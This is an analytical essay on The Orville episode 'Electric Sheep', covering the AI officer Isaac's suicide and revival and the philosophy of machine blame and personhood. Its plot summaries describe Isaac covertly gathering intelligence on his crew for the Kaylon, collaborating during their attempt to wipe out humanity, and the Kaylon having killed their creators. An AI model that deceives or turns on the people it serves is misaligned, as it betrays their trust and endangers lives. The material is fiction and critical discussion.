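# The Orville's "Electric Sheep" (2022): the suicide of an AI crew member and the question of machine personhood

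## Isaac, the Kaylon and the attack on Earth

"Electric Sheep", which Hulu released on 2 June 2022, opens the third season of the American science fiction series *The Orville*. Isaac, an artificial officer whose people have attacked Earth, ends his life after his crewmates shun him, and the crewmate who hates him most brings him back. The episode draws discussion because its characters mourn Isaac's death as a suicide, though it remains unclear whether he feels anything and how much blame he deserves for the attack.

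Seth MacFarlane, until then best known for the animated comedy *Family Guy*, created *The Orville* and plays its captain, Ed Mercer. The series ran on Fox for two seasons from September 2017 before moving to Hulu. It follows the *Orville*, a 25th-century exploratory ship in the service of the Planetary Union, an alliance of worlds that includes Earth. The premise resembles *Star Trek*, and MacFarlane has always acknowledged the influence. In Television Academy's *Written in the Stars*, the executive producer Brannon Braga recalls him talking for years about making *Star Trek* or something like it. In an August 2019 podcast interview, *Seth MacFarlane on Using Science Fiction to Explore Humanity*, MacFarlane told the physicist Sean Carroll that the newer *Star Trek* shows had moved to season-long plots, which left room for a series with a fresh idea each week. Jeremy Brett's review for the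 Science Fiction Research Association, *The Orville, Season 2* (2021), suggests that MacFarlane may be the better custodian of the *Star Trek* legacy.

Isaac belongs to the Kaylon, a race of artificial beings. Hoping for an alliance, the Union had offered a post to any Kaylon willing to serve, and Isaac took it to study biological life and report home. He says he has no emotions and tells humans that he considers them intellectually inferior, but he grows close to the ship's doctor, Claire Finn, and her sons Marcus and Ty. In an earlier second-season episode, he dates Finn for research, leaves her when he has enough data, then returns because he feels incomplete without her. MacFarlane told Carroll that he took the idea from "I've Grown Accustomed to Her Face", the song in *My Fair Lady* in which a cold man admits only to having got used to a woman. The idea let Isaac register Finn's absence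 in a way that suited a machine.

Viewers often compare Isaac with Data, the android officer of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Mark Jackson, who plays Isaac, understands the comparison, but he told Winter Is Coming that the characters differ in an important way because Data was designed to live among humans and "Isaac was never designed for humans". Isaac has to rework himself to get on with them, which Jackson calls "not an easy thing". In 2019, The A.V. Club's *The Orville takes Isaac home in a fantastic episode* had made the related point that Isaac, unlike other shipboard androids, has no wish to become more human. Bleeding Cool's *'The Orville' Season 2, Episode 8 "Identity, Pt. 1"*, from the same year, criticizes the crew, arguing that they press their own humanity onto Isaac and accept him for as long as he acts the way they want. The reviewer wondered how long that could last.

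### "Identity"

Fox broadcast the two-part story "Identity" on 21 and 28 February 2019. Isaac collapses at the start, just after he and Finn have told the boys that they are a couple. Nobody aboard can repair him, so Mercer takes the ship to the Kaylon home world, where he also hopes to win the Kaylon as allies. Their leader, Kaylon Primary, explains that they switched Isaac off because he had finished his mission, and that they mean to take him apart and recycle him. Finn talks them into restarting him. Isaac announces that he is staying on the planet, attends a farewell party, and on his way out drops a drawing that Ty has made for him. Ty follows him to return it and finds tunnels full of bones. The bones belong to the Builders, the biological people who made the first Kaylon, kept them as servants and were killed by them.

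Isaac then tells the officers why he had been gathering data. According to The Orville Wiki's fan-written *Identity, Pt. 1*, his purpose was to examine whether the Union's species were worth preserving, and the Kaylon have concluded from his findings that they are not. TV Fanatic's *Identity, Pt.1* describes the mission in the same way and attributes it to the Kaylon's plan to expand to other worlds. Finn angrily asks Isaac whether he agrees, but Isaac does not answer. Armed Kaylon board the ship, kill those who resist and set a course for Earth with a fleet.

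It is unclear how much the capture of the ship depended on Isaac. According to the blog post Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *The Orville S2.8* (2019), his harmless-looking reports were intelligence on the ship and its defences, and the boarding parties used command codes that he had shared. The other two accounts mention no codes. In The Orville Wiki's version, the Kaylon override the ship's systems, as they had already done once on its approach, while Isaac lay inert in sick bay. The codes may therefore not have mattered much, but the reports did, because the Kaylon based their verdict on them.

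On the voyage to Earth, Isaac works for the Kaylon. He escorts the captive officers to a briefing where Primary orders them to pass the fleet off as a diplomatic mission. When Mercer slips a coded warning to another Union ship, the Kaylon destroy it and choose a young ensign to die in an airlock as Mercer's punishment. Isaac objects that the ensign's engineering knowledge is essential. Primary sends him to upgrade the shields, Isaac goes, and the ensign dies. Primary then questions him about his sympathy for humans and gives him *Roots*, Alex Haley's saga of American slavery, as evidence of what they are like. In TV Fanatic's *Identity, Pt.2*, Isaac replies that he has not seen such behaviour in present-day humans. Scott Snowden's *'The Orville' Gives Us an Action-Packed Conclusion in 'Identity, Part II'* has him add that killing crew members will only strengthen the resolve of the rest.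 Isaac argues from usefulness and evidence, and does not say in any of these accounts that the killing is wrong.

Isaac turns against the Kaylon over Ty. After the Kaylon catch the boy helping to send a warning to Earth, Primary orders Isaac to kill him as a test of loyalty. According to Den of Geek's *The Orville Season 2 Episode 9 Review*, Isaac first returns to his tactical argument, saying that killing Ty would harden the crew. When that fails, he tears off Primary's head, shoots the other Kaylon in the room and takes Ty to the bridge. He gives Ty the codes to the shuttle bay, where the Kaylon are holding the crew, and asks him to tell his mother that Isaac is sorry. Then he sets off a pulse that shuts down every Kaylon aboard, including himself.

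Isaac never explains why he changed sides, which the A.V. Club's *The Orville goes big and goes home* counts in the episode's favour. Brett attributes the change to the family ties Isaac had formed with Finn and her children. The season finale strongly supports this: in an alternate timeline where Finn never joins the ship, Isaac never changes sides and the Kaylon win. The attachment was therefore necessary to what he did, but that doesn't settle whether he felt anything. Den of Geek's reviewer suspected that he did, and that Primary, too, felt vengeful or afraid.

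The freed crew reach Earth in time for the battle. According to The Orville Wiki, the Union loses 32 ships within minutes and the Kaylon lose six. More losses follow, including the USS *Quimby*, and the *Orville* takes a hit that kills many of its crew. A fleet of the Krill, a reptilian people usually at odds with the Union, then arrives and turns the fight, and the remaining Kaylon retreat. *Review of The Orville* (Brett, 2023) puts the number of Union and Krill dead in the thousands.

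Critics give conflicting accounts of Isaac's part in the attack. Brett wrote in 2023 that Isaac led the invasion "in large part", but in Brett's 2021 review the Kaylon "hijack" Isaac along with the ship. Winter Is Coming's interviewer writes that he "was programmed to turn against his companions". According to The Spool (2019), he plainly betrayed his friends, and Vanessa Armstrong writes in *Seth MacFarlane reveals why 'The Orville' premiere revisits a major Season 2 episode* that he "let" the Kaylon take the ship.

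The plot supports neither the view that Isaac led the attack nor the view that he was programmed or hijacked. Primary gives the orders, and the Kaylon reach their verdict while planning to scrap Isaac, the emissary who supplied the data. But Isaac also argues with Primary, obeys him when the victim is a stranger and kills him when the intended victim is Ty, which is hard to reconcile with programming or hijacking. The word "let" seems about right for his role, or slightly too kind, because he also did the spying. It is unclear whether he knew from his first day aboard that his reports might condemn everyone he met. Jackson sums up Isaac as "technically responsible for a lot of deaths, but technically saved millions as well".

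After the battle, Yaphit, a gelatinous engineer, restarts Isaac. The Union's council considers dismantling him, and Admiral Halsey, Mercer's superior, wants at least an "off switch". Mercer offers his personal guarantee instead. In TV Fanatic's recap, he argues that such a device would enslave Isaac as the Builders had enslaved the other Kaylon. The A.V. Club's reviewer points to the practical risk, since the same thinking had led the Kaylon to murder their makers. According to The Spool, Mercer also argues that Isaac is now "all alone" and knows things about the Kaylon that the Union will need if they return. Halsey agrees, subject to the council's consent. Finn tells Isaac that forgiveness takes time but must have a beginning. Halsey and a few senior officers have settled the matter without giving the rest of the crew a say.

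### Sentience, status, agency and personhood

Mercer's objection to the off switch works only if Isaac, unlike a shuttle, is the sort of being that can be enslaved. Four terms help describe that sort of being.

*Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being has *moral status* if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it and not merely damage it. A *moral agent* is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A newborn baby is sentient and has moral status but is not a moral agent, since it isn't responsible for what it does. A *person* is a being with the standing that people ordinarily give to adult humans, though they disagree about which traits this requires.

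Isaac's statement that he has no emotions is relevant to the first of these but doesn't settle it. Pain is unpleasant but isn't an emotion, and Primary says that the Builders punished the first Kaylon with simulated pain. MacFarlane hasn't kept the terms separate either. When he discussed Isaac's romance with Finn, he told Carroll it was reasonable to expect an artificial intelligence to become conscious one day, and said, "He's a person." A minute later he described the problem of writing the romance as finding a version of emotion for "somebody who can't feel". He was probably talking as a dramatist, with no theory in mind, though he may think that a person need not feel.

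### How the episode came about

Braga and André Bormanis worked out the story of "Identity", in which Isaac betrays his friends, in late 2016 or early 2017, before the series had aired. They meant it as the first season's finale, but the producers held it back to develop the characters first. The writers had no such plan for the aftermath. MacFarlane told Carroll that he had no idea whether the audience would accept something so dark. He said it became the series' most popular story, but by then the rest of the season was already written. Viewers asked online what would happen to Isaac, and for five more episodes he carried on aboard much as before.

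"We just went right at it," MacFarlane told Armstrong about the decision to begin the third season there. He explained the gap after the fact by saying there had been a lot of conflict on board that "maybe we weren't seeing". The writer and executive producer David A. Goodman told Armstrong that the story needed a newcomer because the writers wanted someone who had suffered a devastating loss in the battle. They couldn't give that loss to an established character, because viewers had already seen how those characters responded. So they invented Ensign Charly Burke, a navigator who blames Isaac for the death of her closest friend, Amanda, and has no old affection for him to soften that blame. Anne Winters, who plays Charly, first filmed the flashback to Amanda's death believing that the two were just colleagues. Some weeks later she learned that Charly had secretly loved Amanda, and MacFarlane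 let her shoot the scene again.

MacFarlane told TVLine's *The Orville Creator, Star Talk About Tackling The Issue Of [Spoiler]* (2022) that taking up suicide "was a result of finding what the show was". The writers had noticed that viewers cared most about the characters, and they stopped looking for places to put punchlines. The choice of subject strained his principle that viewers should be able to watch any episode without having followed the rest, so the writers used flashbacks and dialogue about past events.

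MacFarlane wrote the script and directed the episode with Jon Cassar. The Orville Wiki's *Electric Sheep* dates a set of script revisions to 3 October 2019, the cast's read-through to 15 October and the first day of filming to 21 October. The pandemic stopped production in March 2020, with about half the season done, according to /Film's *'The Orville' Season 3 May Be On Its Way*. Work resumed that December. It stopped again in January 2021, according to CinemaBlend's *Huzzah! Seth MacFarlane's The Orville Celebrates Season 3 Going Back Into Production*. Hulu then set a release date of 10 March 2022 and moved it to June. MacFarlane wrote this story about grief and isolation before the pandemic, but audiences saw it afterwards. The episode runs for about 70 minutes, while the Fox episodes ran for less than 50.

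The episode's title almost certainly comes from Philip K. Dick's 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which a bounty hunter tracks androids that pass for human and identifies them with an empathy test. The Orville Wiki describes this only as a general belief. If MacFarlane did have Dick in mind, it was probably not because of the novel's film adaptation, since he told Carroll that he "never really got into *Blade Runner*".

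## The crew's anger and whether Isaac can be guilty

"Electric Sheep" opens with a nightmare of Marcus's, the elder of Claire Finn's two sons. He runs through the ship during the Battle of Earth and finds his brother Ty in the family's quarters. Isaac comes in without a word, and his face opens into a set of jaws. The dream makes a monster of Isaac, who saved Ty in the real attack by killing the Kaylon leader.

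The *Orville* is docked above Earth for a refit. In TV Fanatic's scene-by-scene recap, the chief engineer, John LaMarr, needs Isaac's lab for half an hour, so Isaac goes to the mess hall. Some crew members let him sit with them, then all leave. One of them, Charly Burke, returns and apologizes. She chats about pancakes, then asks whether he knows about the battle, since he was inactive during it. He says he has downloaded all the data on "the event", and the word bothers her.

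Charly had served on the *Quimby*, where more than 300 people died in the battle, according to Den of Geek. She and her friend Amanda reached an escape pod, but the launch mechanism had jammed, and Amanda gave her life to launch it by hand. Charly tells Isaac it's a shame he can't feel anything, because "you deserve to feel all the pain in the universe". She also advises him to stay out of the mess hall because the sight of him makes people sick. When he returns to the lab, he finds "MURDERER" painted in red on the wall.

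Isaac confirms to the senior officers that the crew have harassed him since his reinstatement, but says he "cannot be hurt" and finds human hatred interesting to observe. The security chief, Talla Keyali, had overheard Charly in the mess hall and looked at Isaac sitting alone, but hadn't joined him.

When Mercer calls Charly in, she tells him that most of the crew are angry and that Isaac's presence insults the dead. Mercer admits that he may have made a mistake in bringing Isaac back, but says he keeps him because only Isaac could find a weakness in the Kaylon. Mercer had argued to Admiral Halsey that an off switch would enslave Isaac. With Charly, he relies instead on Isaac's usefulness, which has no bearing on whether Isaac is guilty.

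The helmsman, Gordon Malloy, usually the most cheerful man aboard, agrees with Charly. Keng (2022), in *The Orville*, quotes him saying he has to force himself to ignore Isaac on the bridge. When Charly wants him to stay angry, he replies that he isn't that masochistic, and she tells him to embrace the masochism and "listen to the ghosts". Siskoid (2023), in *The Orville #27*, calls Malloy's attitude the healthier one. It probably is for Malloy, though Charly is the one who tells Isaac directly what she holds against him.

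Keyali traces the paint to Marcus, who isn't sorry. He says nightmares keep him awake and that he wants to leave the ship if Isaac stays. According to ctg, a viewer describing the scene in the forum thread *The Orville*, Marcus protests that Isaac killed thousands but he himself is getting the blame. Finn brings Isaac to the boys' bedroom to apologize. Marcus tells him nobody wants him aboard and that he wishes Isaac were dead.

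### Four charges

The word on the wall combines the accusations that Isaac helped cause the deaths, that he is to blame for them, that he is answerable for what all the Kaylon did, and that he should suffer. Each needs its own evidence. Most of them can be separated using distinctions that the legal philosopher John Danaher draws in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Causal responsibility is the link between an agent's act and an outcome. Moral responsibility also requires that the agent had the capacities that make blame appropriate and used them at the time. Liability is what the agent must then bear, such as compensation or punishment. All three apply to a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian, but Danaher argues that they need not occur together when robots are involved. He was writing before *The Orville* first aired, about everyday machines such as self-driving cars.

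Isaac did help cause the deaths, though less directly than Charly implies. He had already shut down himself and the Kaylon aboard the *Orville* when the *Quimby* was fighting, so he could neither help nor harm Amanda. He contributed earlier, through the reports he sent home. According to TV Tropes, the Kaylon never considered joining the Union and wanted his information for an invasion. If that's right, they might well have attacked without him, though they would have known less about their enemy. He also helped save Earth, which matters in judging what he did, but he still helped cause the attack.

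Blame depends on what Isaac knew and what he could have done. Danaher's standard for blame that merits punishment is that the agent intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. Isaac may not have known what his reports could lead to when he filed them. He certainly knew once the Kaylon had seized the ship, and he kept working for them. He raised only practical objections to the killing of the ensign, then obeyed Primary. The A.V. Club noted that he gave curt, evasive answers when the captive crew looked for some sign of attachment. The case for blaming him is much stronger for the voyage to Earth than for the reporting.

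The obvious defence of Isaac is that the Kaylon built him and gave him the mission, so blaming him is like blaming a missile. This defence fails to the extent that Isaac is autonomous. In *Killer Robots*, an article on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) writes that an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, and to that extent nobody else is responsible for them. Isaac's rescue of Ty fits this description, since the Kaylon had ordered the opposite. The rescue broke their hold on the ship and gave Earth a chance, so it is the strongest point in his favour. But it also suggests that he was able to disobey, and he hadn't done so for the ensign.

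His defenders could reply that the ability came late, and emerged only when a child he had lived alongside was threatened. That would make Isaac similar to the child soldiers in Sparrow's comparison. They make real choices, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't grasp the full moral weight of what they do, so they aren't fit to be punished. Isaac is far more intelligent than a child, but the excuse depends on moral understanding rather than intelligence. On the voyage he kept arguing that killing was unhelpful. If he didn't know it was also wrong, he is less guilty than a human collaborator would be.

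The third charge is the weakest. Keng thinks Charly wants Isaac to suffer on behalf of all Kaylon, and in TV Fanatic's recap she does hold him accountable for the lives "the Kaylon" took. Isaac can't be guilty of orders he didn't give, especially when the Kaylon who gave them had planned to scrap him and he ended up fighting them. The charge still has some merit because he came aboard as their emissary, and an emissary can be asked to speak for his people.

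*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) describes a similar transfer of blame outside fiction. In 2018, a self-driving car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. People there later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. The vans belonged to a different company, Waymo, and had no connection with the accident. Isaac, unlike the vans, took part in the attack he is blamed for. But when the crew also hold him responsible for what every other Kaylon did, they are doing much the same as the people who attacked the vans.

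Screen Rant reads the shunning as workplace bullying and prejudice, and Siskoid calls what Marcus did a hate crime. "Prejudice" fits the third charge well but the second poorly, because someone who resents Isaac for what he himself did on the way to Earth would have the same grievance against a human officer.

### Pain he cannot feel

Charly's remark about pain belongs to the fourth charge, and it is closely related to an article Sparrow wrote fifteen years before the episode. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers couldn't foresee or control what a learning system would choose, and the commanding officer didn't pick the target, so the remaining candidate is the machine. Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a fit object of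 punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. Locking the machine up or destroying it might satisfy people's wish for revenge, but it would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way they found morally compelling. A victim's grieving relative wouldn't count friction in its gears as suffering of that kind. If a machine could suffer in the required way, it would be what Sparrow calls a "moral person", and people would owe it redress if they punished it by mistake.

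Charly is very nearly that grieving relative. If Isaac can't suffer, then on Sparrow's account nobody can punish him and he isn't morally responsible, so he doesn't deserve the pain. If he can suffer, he may deserve some of it, but then he is wrong to say that he cannot be hurt, and the crew have been tormenting a person for weeks or months. Her complaint assumes that he is both guilty and unable to suffer, which Sparrow's account rules out. It makes more sense as frustration that nothing she does to the person she hates will make any difference to him.

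Danaher's retribution gap describes a frustration like hers. People who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. He cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Malloy's word "masochistic" fits this behavior fairly well. Robots will cause more harm as they act more independently, but they will probably lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended nor foreseen the harm. People will then want to punish someone even though nobody deserves it. One danger, Danaher argues, is that they will settle on a scapegoat.

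Charly's situation doesn't exactly match the cases Danaher has in mind, where nobody is guilty. The Kaylon who planned the attack plainly are guilty, if Kaylon can be guilty at all, but Isaac has killed their leader and the survivors are out of reach. Isaac may be guilty of something too, but Charly has no culprit who can be both caught and made to suffer.

Somebody might, in principle, be able to make Isaac suffer. *The Orville's From Unknown Graves Asks Us to Consider the Flawed Logic* (2022), a review of a later episode, describes two Builder children gleefully torturing their android with a device that inflicts pain. If a similar device worked on Isaac, Charly could inflict what she says he deserves, but she would be treating him as the Builders treated the first Kaylon.

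The philosopher Zac Cogley replies to both Sparrow and Danaher in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, which concerns military robots and doesn't discuss Isaac. He denies that responsibility requires suffering. He imagines a robot with "machine guilt". It would register that it had done wrong and how seriously, and would change its future conduct as a result, without any unpleasant feeling. On his account, we blame wrongdoers to mark their acts as wrong and to get them to acknowledge it, and such a robot could respond to blame in both ways. If people still feel cheated because the robot isn't in pain, Cogley thinks the problem is their desire to hurt it.

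This is the better account of blame, because it explains why people blame wrongdoers they don't intend to harm. Sparrow can reply that blame without the prospect of suffering only corrects errors. But human guilt corrects errors too, and an honest admission and a change of conduct are worth having for a victim who wants them. Charly could reasonably demand both from Isaac.

In ctg's account, Finn prompts Isaac to apologize to Marcus for what Isaac's species has done, which is the kind of apology a diplomat makes. When a government apologizes, people expect it to admit the deed and stop doing it, and few ask whether it feels remorse. Marcus's complaint is more personal, because Isaac had become part of his family before the attack. Keng suggests that Marcus wants Isaac to have emotions so that Isaac can understand his trauma.

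Remorse is painful and hard to fake, so it would give the injured person some evidence that an apology is sincere. Isaac can offer other evidence, because he turned on his own people and shut himself down to free the crew. *The Tin Man gets his heart in 'The Orville'*, on a later episode, contrasts him with a Kaylon whom scientists have given emotions, saying that both have regrets but only the other Kaylon can feel remorse. An apology based on regret alone can still be honest if Isaac judges his conduct wrong and would act differently now. Marcus doesn't have to accept it, and he wouldn't have learned what Isaac thought of his own part from an apology for the whole species.

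### Person or machine

Gary Varner, a science fiction reviewer and not the philosopher of the same name, writes in Mind Matters' *Should We Love or Hate an Intelligent Robot?* that viewers have to accept Isaac as more than his programming, and so as partly responsible for the attack. They also have to sympathize with him because he is a robot who managed to override that programming. Varner finds the series' switches between these views arbitrary. He also considers Charly's accusation unfair, since Isaac was following his government's orders and later helped prevent the Union's destruction.

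Part of this objection assumes that responsibility and feeling go together. Cogley cites psychological research suggesting that people judge a mind's capacity to think and act separately from its capacity to feel, and that they generally rate robots high on the first and low on the second. In one experiment he describes, a robot judging a game wrongly insisted that players had found too few items. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held it at least somewhat accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable. People can therefore blame Isaac for his choices and believe that he feels nothing without contradiction. It is also consistent to praise him for saving Ty and blame him for obeying Primary, because both judgments assume that he could choose.

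Whether a being could really be responsible for its choices and feel nothing about them is a harder question, because experiments on what people believe can't settle it. It seems possible if the being understands why harm matters to those who suffer it and can act on that understanding. A surgeon who felt nothing for her patients could still be at fault for operating carelessly. It is less clear whether Isaac has that understanding. He calls the battle "the event" and studies the crew's hatred as data, which suggests that he has little grasp of what they lost. But he also sent Finn an apology before he shut himself down, when he had no practical use for one. He probably understood enough to deserve some blame for the voyage, but far less than would justify what Charly wishes on him.

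Varner is more convincing about the sympathy. Overriding its programming is a reason to admire a machine, but not to pity it. Viewers who feel sorry for Isaac at the empty table must either doubt his claim that he cannot be hurt or believe that the crew can wrong him without hurting him.

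## Isaac's suicide, his revival and whether he is a person

When Marcus says "I wish you were dead", Isaac shows no distress. According to MovieWeb (2022), Finn hopes the outburst hasn't hurt Isaac, and he answers that he has no feelings to offend. He walks alone to a viewing corridor and looks out into space for a long time. Then he returns to his lab and records a log of improvements to the ship's systems, adding "I offer my best wishes to the Finn family". He ends his life by destroying his circuits.

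Finn is the character who calls Isaac's act suicide. In dialogue that Keng quotes, Keyali asks how Isaac could get to that point with no emotions. "I never believed that," Finn replies, adding that they are now seeing how much he really felt. Levinson, in *Review of 'The Orville' 3.1*, asks whether something that was never biologically alive can commit suicide. It probably can. Suicide requires understanding that an act will end one's existence and doing it for that purpose, and Isaac meets both conditions whatever he is made of.

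### Mourning and revival

According to MovieWeb, Isaac's death relieves Charly, Malloy and most of the crew, but devastates his friends. Finn tells Marcus that the decision was Isaac's alone. Marcus says he is fine, but he doesn't sleep. Finn feels nothing at first. She tells the first officer, Kelly Grayson, that her grief is like a time when she ran out of water and kept a pebble in her mouth to produce saliva.

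Mercer gives the eulogy while Marcus listens from outside the room. Siskoid quotes a line, apparently from the eulogy, that Isaac was "as passionate or as stoic as we made him in our minds". Finn later finds Ty in the ship's simulator, talking to a simulated Isaac. She warns him that holding on to the dead like this is unhealthy, and he leaves. She then opens the restaurant simulation Isaac had made for one of their dates, sits at their old table and weeps. Keng wonders whether the simulation might have helped Ty, who had never needed Isaac to have feelings and only wanted him there to receive affection.

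The refit ends and the ship sets out, partly to deliver Isaac's body to scientists. LaMarr is in bed with Irillia, a Dakeeli woman, when he finds a fork that Isaac once gave him for his birthday. She explains that her people regard suicide as a personal choice and honour the memory of the dead. LaMarr angrily rejects the idea that suicide is a personal choice, but when he hears her talk of memory, he runs to Engineering. Inside a chip from Isaac's head he finds a far smaller memory store, which might make it possible to rebuild Isaac's mind. Only Charly can do the work, because it requires visualizing four dimensions.

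Charly refuses, saying that Isaac "deserves to be dead". Mercer argues that she has a duty to a crewmate and that humans must be better than the Kaylon. A Kaylon ship then attacks, the *Orville* hides in a planet's storms, and the memory store begins to fail. Charly refuses a direct order, and Mercer relieves her of duty. Brownhill (2022), in *Fan Collective Unimatrix 47*, defends Charly, pointing out that nobody compels people to give up a kidney. She also cites a *Next Generation* episode in which Captain Picard never orders his officer Worf to give blood to a dying Romulan. The comparison is imperfect because Mercer wants Charly's work, not part of her body. Brownhill acknowledges that commanders can order people to rescue a crewmate they dislike, but she doubts that this is such a case.

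Marcus changes Charly's mind after Mercer failed to. He tells her that Isaac's death was his fault and that he hadn't really wanted Isaac to die. She says, as Finn had, that the decision was Isaac's alone. But she sees how much the boy is suffering from guilt, and she revives Isaac for Marcus's sake. When Isaac turns to her, she tells him, "I didn't do it for you."

If the decision to die was Isaac's alone, the crew needed a reason to reverse it. Siskoid objects that nobody asks whether they should revive him. He agrees that anyone who finds a suicide in time ought to try to save the person, but by this point the crew have already held a funeral. Irillia comes closest to defending Isaac's choice, but she does so before anyone knows they can revive him.

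In *Robots with Moral Status?*, the philosopher David DeGrazia (2022) argues that an autonomous robot would have a right to refuse its equivalent of medical treatment. To act autonomously, an agent must act intentionally, with sufficient understanding, free enough of controlling influences, and in light of its own values. Isaac acted intentionally, but he probably didn't understand enough, since he later admits to Finn that he had overlooked something important. The crew couldn't have known this when they revived him, and they couldn't ask him. Reviving him let him reconsider, which seems a good enough reason for doing it.

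### Isaac's calculation and Finn's replies

In sick bay, Isaac tells Finn that his presence was "detrimental" to the crew. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Isaac's presence makes the crew less efficient, because it distresses them.
2. His absence would cost them little.
3. The right course is whichever makes the crew most efficient.
4. So Isaac should be gone.

He states the first two premises and assumes the third. The log he left helps make the second true, because the crew can carry out his improvements without him. Screen Rant calls this the AI version of a person's belief that everyone would be better off if they were dead.

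Isaac's reasoning for his suicide is a calculation, not remorse. He doesn't say that he did wrong on the voyage to Earth or that he deserves to die, and the same argument would apply to an innocent officer whom the crew happened to hate. At most, it shows that he should leave the ship, which he could have done by transferring. In the forum thread on the episode, ctg asks why the Union doesn't keep him in a laboratory until he solves the Kaylon problem. Isaac apparently saw no important difference between working elsewhere and not existing. He may have learned this from the Kaylon, who switched him off when he finished his mission and meant to recycle him.

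Finn first replies that Isaac assumed the future would be the same as the present. The crew are angry now, she says, but attitudes change with time. In MovieWeb's account, she adds that he has proved his worth before and that the crew will need him again, and Isaac admits that this hadn't occurred to him.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that hostility towards Isaac reduces the crew's efficiency by 10 units a month and that his work adds 6. If nothing changes, the crew lose 4 units a month by keeping him, and he is right that they would do better without him. Now suppose that the hostility halves every six months, so that after *t* months it reduces efficiency by 10 × 2^(−*t*/6) units a month. The reduction falls to 6 units a month after about 4.4 months, and from then on his work adds more than the hostility takes away. By then the crew have lost about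 8 units in total, which they recover by about 10 months from the start. After a year they are about 7 units ahead, whereas Isaac would have predicted a loss of 48.

The reply depends on how fast the anger fades, which Finn can't know. If the anger took two years to halve, the crew would need more than three years to recover the loss, and if it never faded, Isaac's prediction would be correct. In the final scene Marcus comes to the lab, seems about to speak to Isaac, and leaves without speaking, so even the boy who begged for Isaac's return hasn't reconciled with him.

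Her second reply disputes the premise that his absence would do little harm. "Dammit, Isaac, you tried to kill yourself!" she says in the dialogue TVLine quotes, and she tells him that the psychological damage to the crew would be much greater if he succeeded. She is the ship's expert on biological life, so he has reason to accept her judgment on this. The damage to her own family is plain, though she must also be assuming that it outweighs the relief Charly and others felt.

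Neither reply challenges the premise that the crew's efficiency should decide the matter. If the crew would never forgive Isaac and nobody would miss him, his conclusion would stand. Another viewer in the forum thread noticed that his explanation and Finn's answer were "both simple strings of logic that ended in opposite conclusions". This may be a good way to help Isaac, since he is more likely to accept a correction to his figures than an appeal to feelings he says he lacks. He promises to come to Finn if he ever thinks of suicide again.

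She mentions Isaac's own importance only once. In the speech that The Orville Wiki reproduces, she tells him that his people would like to see the crew dead, "but you're also a person". She then immediately returns to the crew's attitudes, adding that "it's a lot harder to hate from up close". But if Isaac is a person, his death is a loss to him as well as to the crew, and he left that out of his calculation.

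Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, consider artificial beings that undervalue themselves in this way. One example is a talking cow designed to want to be eaten, which cheerfully goes to its death so that diners can enjoy a steak. Schwitzgebel and Garza suppose that the cow is the diners' moral equal, so it is wrong to value its life less than their meal, and they blame its makers for this mistake. They propose that anyone who designs an artificial being with human-like moral status should give it a proper appreciation of its own value.

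Unlike the cow, Isaac was not built to die for humans, and he considers them his intellectual inferiors. He leaves his own life out of consideration rather than ranking it below theirs. His case still supports the same worry, because it shows that a machine could fail to value its own life without being servile. His low opinion of his own importance is therefore poor evidence that he has none.

### Whether Isaac feels anything

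Mark Jackson, who plays Isaac, says in Looper's *The Orville's Mark Jackson Discusses Acting Like A Robot* that the character does things only because they make sense to him, and that the challenge is "to always remember that he doesn't have emotions". Gizmodo also takes the view that Isaac lacks emotions, and describes him as shutting himself down because his presence had become a distraction. Den of Geek's reviewer, struck by the long look into space, thinks Isaac "can feel something on some level". MovieWeb's reviewer believes he loves the Finns in a way that his biological colleagues can't understand. Keng thinks that both the characters and the audience project emotions onto him, and that Finn has a motive for doing so because she needs him to have feelings if he is to return hers.

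Isaac's farewell is the best evidence that he has feelings, because his good wishes to the Finns, unlike the technical part of the log, don't serve the crew's efficiency. But he has lived among humans for years and knows how they say goodbye, so he might have included the line as a courtesy. Brownhill reports that when Finn asks him afterwards how he feels, he says he doesn't understand the question. Jackson's view also fits better with a later episode in which Isaac briefly gains emotions, which suggests he didn't have them before.

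Isaac probably has no human-like emotions, but things may still matter to him. DeGrazia counts any form of caring as sentience, including satisfaction when an aim succeeds and frustration when it fails. His example is a robot that has no bodily sensations but is annoyed at getting a child to school late. Isaac returned to Finn because he felt incomplete without her, and he turned on his own people to save Ty. If he cared about either of them in DeGrazia's sense, he is sentient, even if he describes his caring flatly.

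### Mattering without feelings

DeGrazia argues that only sentient beings have moral status. In his view, others can act for a being's sake only if it has interests, and it has interests only if its experiences can be pleasant or unpleasant. He imagines a robot that thinks consciously and has aims of a sort, but has no moods and finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant. He concludes that nobody could do anything for its sake, so it lacks moral status. On this account, if Isaac is like this robot, the crew damaged a valuable colleague but didn't wrong him, and they should mourn his death only for its effect on others.

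David Chalmers reaches the opposite conclusion in *Reality+* (2022). He imagines "Vulcans", named after the *Star Trek* species but more extreme, who are conscious and have goals but feel no pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for a trivial convenience, and concludes that consciousness is enough for moral status, even without the capacity to suffer. If Isaac is conscious and otherwise as Jackson describes him, he would be such a Vulcan, and destroying him would be a serious wrong. It is less clear that shunning him would be, unless it interfered with something he valued.

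DeGrazia considers a similar objection about angel-like beings who feel nothing but want to act morally. He replies that if they care whether they succeed, they will feel frustrated when someone stops them, so they are sentient after all. If they are wholly indifferent, they are invulnerable and have no interests to protect. He compares them to an omnipotent God, who would deserve reverence but have no moral status.

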